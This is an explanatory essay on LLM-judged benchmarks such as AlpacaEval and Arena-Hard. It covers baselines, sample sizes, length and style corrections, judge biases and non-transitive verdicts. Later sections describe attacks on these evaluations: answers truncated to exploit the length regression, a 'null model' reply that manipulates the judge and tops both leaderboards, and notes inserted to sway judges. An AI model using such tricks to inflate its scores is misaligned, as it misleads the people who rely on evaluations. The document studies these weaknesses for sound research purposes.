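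This happens because the Bradley–Terry curve is steep around 50% and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%. A small gain in strength raises the win rate about 13 times as much on a prompt where the candidate wins half the time as on one where it wins 2% of the time. Against the baseline that is strong at code, both candidates lose almost every coding prompt, so Y's advantage of 1.2 in code raises its win rate on that topic by only four percentage points, while X's smaller advantage of 1 in writing raises its win rate there by 15. The choice of baseline therefore affects how much each topic counts, even if the benchmark has equal numbers of prompts on each. Topics on which the baseline is about as good as the candidates count most, and those on which it is far better or far worse hardly count.

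In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) assume a separate set of Bradley–Terry strengths for every prompt, and note that win rates averaged over prompts then no longer follow a single Bradley–Terry model. To estimate the strengths, they trained language models on up to 1.5 million Arena votes and tested the predictions on 41,507 other votes. A single overall ranking predicted these votes better than a coin flip did, and prompt-specific strengths improved on the ranking by several times that margin. By their estimates, OpenAI's o1-mini was much better than GPT-4o at arithmetic and much worse at writing a suspenseful horror story. Both models date from 2024, but the same mathematical problem arises for any group of models whose relative strengths vary by prompt.

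Tests with an answer key show the same variety. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that 29.5% of model pairs changed order between questions on science and questions on art and sports. Those scores are shares of correct answers, so neither a judge nor a baseline could have caused the reversals. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) adds that a model can excel at complex coding tasks but get little credit in an overall ranking, because such tasks make up a small part of the data.

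People also differ in what they want from an answer. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, 2026) argues that a single Bradley–Terry score can misrepresent groups of users with different preferences. To avoid leaving any large group dissatisfied, it proposes a ranking in which no more than a small share of users, on the order of 1/k, prefer any given model outside the top k to all k models in it. In Arena's data, the usual ranking sometimes violates this condition. The verdicts of a single LLM judge contain no record of disagreements between users.

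A round-robin makes the ranking less dependent on any one opponent but doesn't remove the dependence. It ranks models by their average win rate against the others, which voting theorists call the Borda score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines this score as the expected win rate against an opponent drawn from some pool, so a benchmark with a fixed baseline is the special case where the pool has one member. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model doesn't avoid the issue. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when preferences depend on something Bradley–Terry leaves out, such as the topic or the user, the fitted strengths follow the Borda order.

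In the example with writing and code, a round-robin between X, Y and the two baselines puts Y ahead of X, with average win rates of 44% and 41%. If two more models with the same strengths as the code specialist joined, X would lead 43% to 42%, even though neither candidate nor the judge's standards had changed. Which candidate is better overall depends on how much weight writing and code should have, and the verdicts alone can't determine that.

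### What a win rate leaves out

There is a good argument for using win rates despite these problems. Zhang and Ranganath start from two requirements for scoring a model with data on preferences between pairs of answers. First, for a single prompt and a fixed pair of answers, the score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the candidate's answer. Second, each prompt and each answer must count in proportion to how often it occurs. They prove that any score that meets both requirements is an average of the form

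score = average of h(probability that the candidate's answer wins)

where h is some increasing function. The ordinary win rate is the case in which h leaves the probability as it is.

The proof doesn't determine which h to use, and the choice can change the ranking of candidates. Suppose one candidate has a 90% chance of winning on the first of two prompts and a 30% chance on the second, while another has a 60% chance on both. Both have a 60% win rate. If h converts each probability into log-odds, the first candidate averages 0.67 and the second 0.41, because log-odds give more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. If a single Bradley–Terry model describes all answers, the same candidate ranks first under every choice of h. Without that assumption, the benchmark's designer has to decide which differences in win probability matter most.

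A win rate does not measure how much better one answer is than another. A judge may be almost certain that an answer with one fewer typing error is better, and equally certain that a working program is better than one that deletes the user's files. Each counts as one win. The weighted labels in Arena-Hard add some information about the size of the difference, but the designers had to choose the weights.

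A win rate also doesn't measure whether either answer is good. Two models that get every mathematics problem wrong can each have a win rate of 50% against the other, and so can two that get every problem right. A rise from 50% to 70% shows that the judge prefers the candidate more often, but the candidate's answers may still be useless. The Bradley–Terry model has the same limitation, because the win probabilities it predicts depend only on differences in strength between models.

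Chatbot Arena collects some of the missing information by letting visitors vote that both answers are bad. Frick and colleagues use these votes to give the scale a fixed point. They add an imaginary bad model with a strength of zero, and set

P(both answers are bad) = 1 / (1 + e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the strengths of the two real models. If e^a and e^b are both 0.5, half the votes should be "both bad". If both are 4, the share falls to one in nine. The two models in each pair are equally likely to beat each other, so a win rate would be 50% in both cases. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have no such verdict, and their scores can't distinguish a contest between two good answers from one between two bad ones.

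### How many prompts tell two candidates apart

Even when the baseline doesn't distort the ranking, it affects how much each prompt contributes to the comparison. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two candidates if their verdicts against the baseline differ. If both candidates beat the baseline, or both lose to it, the prompt adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't help to separate them.

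The share of informative prompts depends on how often models beat the baseline. Suppose that on some prompt a share p of the candidates beats it and the rest lose. If one picks two candidates at random, the chance that the first wins and the second loses is about p(1 − p), and the chance of the reverse is the same. The prompt therefore separates about 2p(1 − p) of all pairs:

| Share of candidates that beat the baseline | Share of pairs told apart |
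|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 20% or 80% | 32% |
| 10% or 90% | 18% |
| 2% or 98% | 4% |

A prompt separates the largest share of candidate pairs when half the candidates beat the baseline. That share is about one half, and slightly higher when there are few candidates. For example, if 10 of 21 candidates win and 11 lose, the prompt separates 110 of 210 pairs, or 52%. A very strong or very weak baseline wastes prompts because nearly all candidates get the same verdict.

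Ties raise the limit because they add a third outcome. A candidate that ties is distinguishable both from those that win and from those that lose. If the shares of wins, ties and losses are w, t and l, the share of pairs told apart is about

1 − w² − t² − l²

Suppose two models have the same win, tie and loss rates against the baseline, and their verdicts are independent. With 40% wins, 20% ties and 40% losses, their verdicts differ on 64% of prompts, and with equal shares they differ on two-thirds. If the judge uses five labels, separating slight wins from strong ones, the maximum is 80%. This is how Don-Yehiya and colleagues could measure averages as high as 61.1% for some baselines, although the lowest was 45.5%. A higher share of these informative prompts doesn't always mean proportionally more information, because a prompt that one model wins and the other ties is weaker evidence than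 one that one model wins and the other loses.

### How many prompts a benchmark needs

The sign test is the simplest way to test whether one candidate is really better than another. It discards the prompts on which both candidates got the same verdict and counts how often each got the better verdict on the rest. If the candidates were equally good, each should come out ahead about half the time, as with coin flips.

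Suppose the true split on informative prompts is 55% to 45%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ask how many such prompts the test needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its power), while allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. A standard approximation gives

n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)² ≈ 617

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The 0.05 in the denominator is the difference between 55% and 50%. Because the formula squares this difference, halving it makes the required number about four times as large.

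These 617 prompts must all be informative. If only 45% of a benchmark's prompts are, it needs 617 / 0.45, or about 1,372 prompts. Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750. The next table also gives the requirement for larger advantages.

| Split on informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total if 61% are informative | Total if 45% are informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% to 45% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
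| 60% to 40% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% to 35% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

Arena-Hard v2.0 is therefore large enough to detect a 60–40 split with any of these baselines, but not a 55–45 split. If 45% of its 750 prompts are informative, that leaves about 338, enough to detect a split of roughly 57 to 43. If there are no ties, that is a difference of about six percentage points between the two candidates' win rates. A 55–45 split is a difference of 4.5 points, because the ten-point gap applies to only 45% of the prompts.

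The calculation is approximate because it uses the average share of informative prompts over all pairs of models, and two very similar candidates may get the same verdict more often than an average pair. It also assumes a one-sided test, which checks only whether a candidate named in advance is better. Testing which of two candidates is better, with no prior expectation, requires a two-sided test and raises the requirement from 617 informative prompts to about 783, or 1,740 prompts in total if 45% are informative. False positives are more likely when a full leaderboard is compared. If 22 models were all equally good, testing each of their 231 pairs separately at the 5% level would produce about a dozen false positives on average.

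The number of votes needed to compare two models directly, including votes by humans, follows the same square law. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of about 2.63 / d² decisive votes for 90% power, where d is the distance from an even split. A model that wins 56% of the time needs about 731 votes, and one that wins 55% needs about 1,050. Lee found that 17.6% of the pairs with at least 200 votes in Chatbot Arena were within ten percentage points of an even split. Two models may still differ if a test on too few votes finds no significant difference between them, or if they are neighbours on an automatic leaderboard with overlapping confidence intervals.

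A test can need fewer prompts if it uses the strength of the judge's preferences. The sign test counts only which candidate got the better verdict on each prompt, so a slight win versus a tie counts as much as a strong win versus a strong loss. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences between the two candidates' verdicts by size and gives larger differences more weight. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated how many prompts it needs by drawing random samples of increasing size from the differences for real pairs of models with an advantage of about five points, until the test detected the advantage in 80% of the samples. At the average share of informative prompts, 54%, it needed about 930 prompts in total, about 19% fewer than the 1,143 needed for the sign test. However, the Wilcoxon test makes stronger assumptions about the data, and 930 prompts is still more than Arena-Hard v2.0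 contains.

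## Experiments that change the answers: length, style and empty replies

Adding prompts makes a win rate more precise but doesn't correct for a judge's consistent preference for long or neatly formatted answers. To test for such preferences, researchers keep the prompts, baseline and judge fixed and change only the candidate's answers. If the score moves by more than chance would explain, the change in the answers caused it.

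### One model, three scores

Dubois and colleagues collected three sets of AlpacaEval answers from each of six models. For the first set, the models received no extra instruction. For the second, they were told to answer "with as much detail as possible", and for the third, to be as concise as they could without leaving out anything necessary. GPT-4 Turbo was one of the six models and also served as the baseline and the judge. Its ordinary answers score 50% by definition, while its concise answers scored 22.9% and its detailed answers 64.3%.

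| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: length-controlled | Ordinary: raw | Ordinary: length-controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
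| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

One sentence in the prompt could therefore decide a comparison between two models. Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 had almost the same raw win rate with their ordinary answers. If Claude's developer had asked for detail in the prompt and GPT-4's had not, Claude would have led by almost nine percentage points.

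All six models date from 2023, and developers have long since replaced them. The experiment still matters because it led to the correction that AlpacaEval applies in its length-controlled columns.

### The length-controlled win rate, term by term

The correction is a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the probability of a win from several terms added together:

P(candidate wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(model + length + instruction)))

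The model term is a single number for each candidate that represents its general advantage over the baseline, like the difference in strengths in the Bradley–Terry model.

The length term is

length = φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

The difference is the length of the candidate's answer minus the length of the baseline's. Dividing it by the standard deviation shows how large it is relative to the usual variation in these differences. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and flattens at both ends, reaching 0.76 at one standard deviation and 0.96 at two. Extra length therefore matters less and less as an answer grows. The number φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this candidate.

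The instruction term accounts for differences in difficulty between prompts. For instance, if the baseline is much better at coding than at other tasks, every candidate is less likely to win on the coding prompts. The term multiplies the prompt's difficulty value by a number for how closely the candidate's results follow those difficulties.

Suppose that on one prompt the model term is −0.5, the instruction term is 0.1 and φ is 1. If the candidate's answer is longer than the baseline's by one standard deviation, the terms add up to 0.36, and the predicted chance of a win is 59%. At two standard deviations, it is 64%. To get the length-controlled estimate, the program sets the length term to zero, which leaves −0.4, or a 40% chance of a win. The length-controlled win rate is the average of these estimates over all 805 prompts.

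For a leaderboard with 128 models, this formula has 1,189 parameters (three for each model and one for each prompt), which the program estimates from about 103,000 verdicts. It first estimates the difficulty of the prompts from all models together. Then it holds those values fixed and fits each model separately, so a new entry doesn't change the scores already on the leaderboard. The result still behaves like a win rate, and the baseline scores 50% against itself.

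With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. On average, the variation across a model's three sets of answers fell from about 25% to 10% of its mean score. The table shows that some models benefited more than others. Mixtral's score hardly moved any more, but the June 2023 GPT-4's score still rose by 12.2 points from concise to detailed, compared with 13.8 before the correction. Some of the remaining gap may reflect quality, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out something useful.

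The correction also changes the scores of models that were not prompted to be brief. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

### An attack on the correction, and the alternatives

If a formula compensates for short answers, developers can try to exploit it by submitting very short ones. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting nearly all of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters. They left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting set of answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%. But almost all the losses coincided with short answers and the wins with answers of normal length, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length.

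The remedy is regularization, a penalty on large values of φ during fitting. It makes the regression attribute poor results to the model term first and use the length term only for the remainder. This reduced the score to 12.2% and had no noticeable effect on ordinary models. The penalty limits the attack but doesn't prevent it, since 12.2% is still more than three times the raw score.

The researchers also tried two simpler corrections. A length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one on prompts where the candidate's answer is longer than the baseline's and one on prompts where it is shorter. A length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

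| Score | Variation across the three length instructions | Points gained by cutting answers short |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 40.8 |

Length balancing fails badly under attack because it gives equal weight to the prompts where the candidate's answer is longer and those where it is shorter, even if one group is tiny. A candidate that wins five prompts with longer answers and loses the other 800 with shorter ones scores (100 + 0) / 2, or 50%. Normalising resists the attack better than the regression does, but the result no longer behaves like a win rate. The regression was also the closest of the four to the Chatbot Arena ranking.

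Another option is to compare only answers of similar length. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of how much verdicts change when the same judge is rerun, rechecked AlpacaEval results on the prompts where the candidate's answer was within 25% of the baseline's length, and also used a regression. Matching lengths requires no assumption about how win rate varies with length. But it discards prompts, and a candidate that nearly always writes much more than the baseline would have few left. The regression is also less reliable for such a candidate, because it must predict results at a length the candidate hardly ever produced.

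### Is length part of quality?

The length-controlled win rate assumes that one wants to compare the two models as if their answers were equally long, as Dubois and colleagues openly state. They regard length as a way for a model to influence the judge without writing better answers, and the correction removes that influence. But an answer may be longer because it contains a necessary warning or a worked example, and then the correction takes away credit that the answer deserved.

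Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested whether the judge rewards length itself. They used AlpacaEval's baseline and judge and altered the answers of GPT-4 Turbo. Answers pasted three times in a row, which added length but no information, had a win rate below 50% against the originals. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost clearly. But detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. They concluded that length affects the verdict mainly through the amount of information in an answer. A prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logical order raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 50% to 70.2%, and Llama 3 70B's from 34.3% to 56.5%.

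These results count against the simplest account of length bias, in which the judge picks whichever answer has more words, but they don't show that the additional information was useful to the person asking. Hu and colleagues still want to keep length out of the comparison. Their variant of the benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has baseline answers in several length ranges and compares each candidate's answer with one from the same range. The judge therefore compares two real answers of similar length, whereas the regression predicts the verdict on a hypothetical pair. This requires the baseline model to write several answers to every prompt, some of them longer or shorter than it would produce by default.

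AlpacaEval's designers originally did not correct for length because people in their data showed a similar preference for longer answers. People chose the longer answer 64% of the time and GPT-4 did so 68% of the time, according to figures reproduced in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024). Dubois and colleagues say the preference became a problem once AlpacaEval was a public leaderboard, because developers could exploit it in the judge in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

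More recent judges also tend to prefer longer answers more than people do. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared answers in seven languages, spending an average of 12 minutes on each pair. Of the 125 English prompts, 100 came from AlpacaEval. Ten of the twelve LLM judges, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, favoured the longer answer more often than the annotators did. In spoken dialogues, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a preference for longer answers of 17.3 percentage points among LLM judges and 12.9 among people. Neither study altered the answers, so the longer ones may have been better. But judges and people saw the same pairs, so a difference in quality that both could see would not explain the judges' stronger preference. In *MTalk-Bench*, people shared most of the preference, so a correction that removes all of it goes further than matching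 human taste requires.

### Arena-Hard's style control

Arena-Hard's style control extends the same idea to formatting. Chatbots often write in markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and lists. Li and colleagues added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the length of the answer and its density of headings, bold text and list items. The chance that A beats B becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)))

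where a and b are the strengths of the models, each z is a difference in one feature, and each g measures how strongly that feature sways the judge. For each feature the program computes

z = (A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

and then rescales the results to make the four features comparable. The formula measures relative differences. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gives a z of 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, although both gaps are 20 tokens. AlpacaEval's formula would treat the two gaps alike. The strengths a and b that come out of the fit are estimates for answers with the same style.

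To test the method, the researchers gave three models style instructions and scored the answers with and without the control. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge.

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 70B: raw | Llama 3.1 70B: controlled | Gemini 1.5 Flash: raw | Gemini 1.5 Flash: controlled | GPT-3.5 Turbo: raw | GPT-3.5 Turbo: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 | 78.6 | 75.5 | 23.1 | 33.2 |
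| As much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 | 80.0 | 71.2 | 25.6 | 28.9 |
| As much markdown as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 | 74.5 | 69.3 | 22.0 | 27.9 |
| No markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 | 61.7 | 62.5 | 18.0 | 30.4 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 | 68.2 | 61.5 | 17.1 | 27.3 |

Without the control for length and markdown, asking the models for detail raised all three scores, Llama's by nine points. With the control, every instruction lowered every model's score. Li and colleagues conclude that developers cannot raise a controlled score by manipulating length or markdown. Their evidence covers three models from 2023 and 2024 and four fixed instructions, and none of the developers was trying to beat the control.

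The control may also overcorrect. Asking Llama for more markdown changed its raw score by only 0.4 points, yet its controlled score fell by 6.8. The judge may have rewarded the formatting while the instruction made the content worse by about as much. Or the penalty may have been too large for this model, because Arena-Hard estimates one set of g values for all candidates, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate φ for each. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Similarly, Gemini without markdown remained 13 points behind ordinary Gemini after the correction, but its answers were also about a fifth shorter and may have contained less. A model given a style instruction writes a whole new answer, so these experiments change style and content together.

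### Rewriting finished answers

Editing existing answers gives more control over what changes. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) made four altered versions of one model's Arena-Hard answers. The model was a version of Llama 3 8B that scored best among those they had tested. They had GPT-4o-mini write three of the versions without changing or removing any factual claim. The first was bland and repetitive, the second as compressed as possible, and the third sarcastic and irritating. For the fourth, they changed one important fact in each answer by hand, for example by replacing "always" with "never".

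| Change to the answers | Loss of score, relative to the unaltered answers |
|---|---|
| Bland | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| Concise | 63% |
| Sarcastic | 96% |

If the unaltered answers had scored 40, the version with wrong facts would have scored about 35 and the sarcastic version less than 2. The judge lowered scores far more for an unpleasant tone than for a factual error in every answer. Part of the difference may come from how much text each edit changed, since the sarcasm ran through the whole answer and the error might be a single word. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, with instructions the researchers had modified. A stronger judge might have caught more of the errors. The result is good evidence that a low-cost judge can miss serious mistakes, but weaker evidence about the judge Arena-Hard normally used.

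Under the modified instructions, the judge also compared the answers on five criteria before naming an overall preference. Across the models, the correlation with the overall score, averaged over four judges, was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. Feuer and colleagues interpret this to mean that the judges give most weight to style. The correlation could also arise if a judge that prefers an answer for any reason then gives it a good style score. The edited answers are better evidence because the researchers controlled what changed in them.

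Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether a judge is easier to distract when it compares two answers than when it grades them one at a time. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, and had the judges evaluate the pair again. Judges switched their preference to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the two directly, and in about 9% when they graded them separately. The four judges were open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones were no more resistant. Because o3-mini is much stronger than the models that wrote the original answers, it may also have improved some of them.

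A second test in the same study avoided this problem. The prompts had formatting rules that a program could check, and both answers in each pair followed all of them. The judges were told to consider only whether the answers followed the rules, yet they declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of comparisons. When they graded each answer alone on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave equal grades in 85 to 93% of cases. This tendency to pick a winner between answers that meet the criterion equally well is a disadvantage of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which both rely on comparisons. But a coarse scale also hides small real differences, which was the original reason for preferring comparisons.

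Whether such preferences are errors depends on what people would choose. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected human votes on pairs of answers altered to differ in length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Because any rewriting by a language model leaves traces, they rewrote each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. The LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The judges also clearly differed from people on length and on vagueness, where they favoured broad statements over specific ones. Most of the vagueness prompts were research questions, for which a vague answer is of little use.

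Judges differ a good deal. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared five judges on pairs of answers that should have tied. In one set, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown and the other was plain prose. In another, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. A judge's bias score is the share of pairs in which it picked the markdown or longer answer, minus the share in which it picked the other answer.

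| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

On a sample of 30 markdown pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Both samples are small. With only 50 padded pairs, Claude's −0.12 is a difference of six pairs and could be chance, but the values of 0.40 and above are very unlikely to be. Soumik also cut some answers off before the end, and all five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of cases. This suggests that even the judges that favoured padding could recognise when the extra length was useful.

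If Gemini 2.5, the official judge of Arena-Hard v2.0, favors markdown as strongly on that benchmark's prompts as in this test, style control has a large bias to correct there. A correction estimated from one judge's verdicts also can't be applied to another's, since the same heading or list may raise an answer's score a lot with Gemini and hardly at all with GPT-4o.

Researchers can also make the answers equally long instead of correcting the scores. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian* newspaper. Four judges, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, compared every pair of models, without a baseline. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer. The researchers then limited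 each summary to a tenth of the article's length, had a program count the words, and sent each summary back to its model until it fitted. After that, the longer summary won 57%, with an average gap of about one word. There were no human votes, so the study can't show whether the longer summaries deserved to win. Still, it shows that a few extra words can accompany a large advantage with recent judges too.

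### One irrelevant reply to every prompt

In October 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues submitted a "null model", a program that ignores the prompt and always returns the same text. The text answered none of the questions, but with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard. The best verified entries at the time had 57.5% and 82.6.

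Replies that only praised themselves, and were the same for every prompt, won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval. The successful reply instead exploited how a judge receives its instructions and the two answers as one continuous text, which lets an answer interfere with the judging. The researchers prepared it without access to the benchmarks' prompts, so keeping the prompts secret would not have prevented the exploit. Grading answers one at a time did not prevent it either, since a similar reply averaged 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

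The length correction made matters worse by adding almost ten points to the raw AlpacaEval win rate of 76.9%, because the reply was short. A regression on length can only correct for the influence of length, so anything else that causes a win still counts as quality.

The experiment shows that a model can score high on these benchmarks without giving useful answers, or even responding to the questions. It isn't evidence that any real leaderboard entry involved cheating, and anyone who read a few of the null model's replies would have noticed the trick at once. The researchers were more concerned that someone might hide a subtler manipulation inside ordinary answers.

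They tested two defences, and neither was sufficient. The first kept the exact wording of the judge's instructions secret and published only paraphrases. With the small Llama 3 8B as judge, a reply developed on the paraphrases still reached 92.1% under the real instructions. The second filtered out text to which a language model assigns low probability. When set loosely enough to let all the baseline's answers through, the filter missed a version of the reply that scored 76.8%.

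Some later judges are harder to manipulate. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) inserted text aimed at the judge into answers from established test sets. When the text was a note to the evaluator, the accuracy of Anthropic's Haiku rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because Haiku counted the note against the answer that contained it. A small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, remained highly vulnerable. The null model's reply is a different kind of manipulation, so these results don't show that a current judge would reject it. They do suggest that replacing an expensive judge with a small one can bring back a weakness that larger models have partly lost.

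### From a change in score to a difference in rank

These experiments show that a feature of the answers can change the score, but not how much of the score gap between two real models is due to that feature. That depends on how much the models differ in the feature and whether the effect is equally strong for both.

The Arena-Hard tests suggest that the number of points gained per extra word varies between models. When asked for detail, Llama 3.1 70B wrote 38% more and gained 9.0 points, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote 42% more and gained 1.4, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 29% more and gained 2.5. The average lengths of two models' answers are therefore not enough to calculate how much of the gap between their scores is due to length.

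Length did not determine the order of the Arena-Hard v0.1 leaderboard. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the longest answers, averaging 861 tokens, and scored 21.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 79.3 and averaged 567 tokens. Across the models, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between average length and score, so length could account for about 13% of the variation in scores. Style control reduced the correlation to 0.19. The 13% does not measure bias, because good models may write more for good reasons, and weak models may pad their answers and still lose.

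A direct test would be to rewrite every leaderboard model's answers to the same length and style, without changing their content, and then rank the models again. Zarei and colleagues came close to this by enforcing a word limit on summaries, which can be written at any length. The test would be much harder on Arena-Hard, because many of the answers are programs, which can stop working when cut to a fixed length.

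## Experiments that change the baseline

Researchers can also replace the baseline while keeping the prompts, the judge and the candidates' answers the same. Each model serves in turn as the baseline for the others. If the verdicts depended only on a single overall strength for each model, every baseline would produce the same ranking, apart from chance.

### Twenty rankings of the same models

In February 2025, Xu and colleagues tested how the baseline affects rankings, using the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval and 20 models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 Turbo compared every pair of models four times on each prompt, twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the four probabilities. They then ranked the models 20 times, using a different model as the baseline each time. Only four models had the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings gave 61% of the models the same rank.

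Exact ranks are a strict standard, however. When two neighbours swap places, both change rank, although 189 of the 190 pairs of models stay in the same order. Four such swaps would be enough to change the ranks of about eight models, or 39%, and would leave Kendall's correlation between the two rankings at about 0.96. Some swaps would also happen by chance, because changing the baseline produces a new set of verdicts. The experiment shows that the ranks of close competitors depend on the baseline, but the percentages don't measure how far the models moved.

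### Inconsistent verdicts on single prompts

Xu and colleagues then checked whether the judge's verdicts on single prompts were transitive. They picked four sets of three models, A, B and C, and had the judge compare A with B, B with C, and A with C on every prompt. They counted a probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. The table gives the percentage of prompts with non-transitive results, with and without this tie rule.

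| Models A, B and C | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, no tie rule | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo, no tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral 7B (all far apart) | 4.0 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 6.0 | 1.2 | 22.5 | 0.2 |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral 7B (first two close) | 4.0 | 1.0 | 22.9 | 1.9 |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 of March 2023 (all close) | 8.4 | 2.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

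GPT-4 Turbo's judgments were most often non-transitive when the three models being compared were closely matched, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's were often non-transitive for every set of three.

The tie rule accounts for most of these cases, and some of them may not be inconsistent. Suppose the judge gives A a probability of 0.52 against B, and B a probability of 0.52 against C. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts 0.54 for A against C. The rule turns this into two ties and a win, which counts as non-transitive even though the three probabilities are consistent. Without the rule, almost only full cycles count, and the share is below 3% for both judges. A judge that picked every winner at random would produce cycles on 25% of prompts.

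GPT-3.5 Turbo's high figures come largely from position bias. On more than 96% of prompts, at least one of its three preferences flipped when the answers swapped places. Averaging the two orders left many of its probabilities close to 0.5, where the rule counts them as ties. Its low share of full cycles doesn't make it a good judge, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle. Xu and colleagues suspect that its remaining preferences reflect other fixed biases, such as one for length.

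The order of the answers also affected GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts. For the three closely matched models, 68 of the 805 prompts had non-transitive results, and on 67 of those at least one preference depended on the order. This overlap doesn't prove that position bias was the cause, because both problems are more likely when answers are nearly equal. The position swap provides better evidence, since it reduced GPT-4 Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17 to 44% compared with a random order. Asking the judge to reason before deciding made its preferences depend less on position but raised the number of non-transitive prompts from 68 to 153.

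Most of this averages out over a whole benchmark. The researchers found no full cycle in the win rates of any of the 1,140 sets of three that the twenty models form. The rankings differed because of milder violations, such as the one among GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. When the researchers kept only one of the four verdicts on each pair, drawn at random, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Benchmarks that save money by judging each pair once in a random order are therefore more prone to the problem.

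### Twenty-two baselines and five judges

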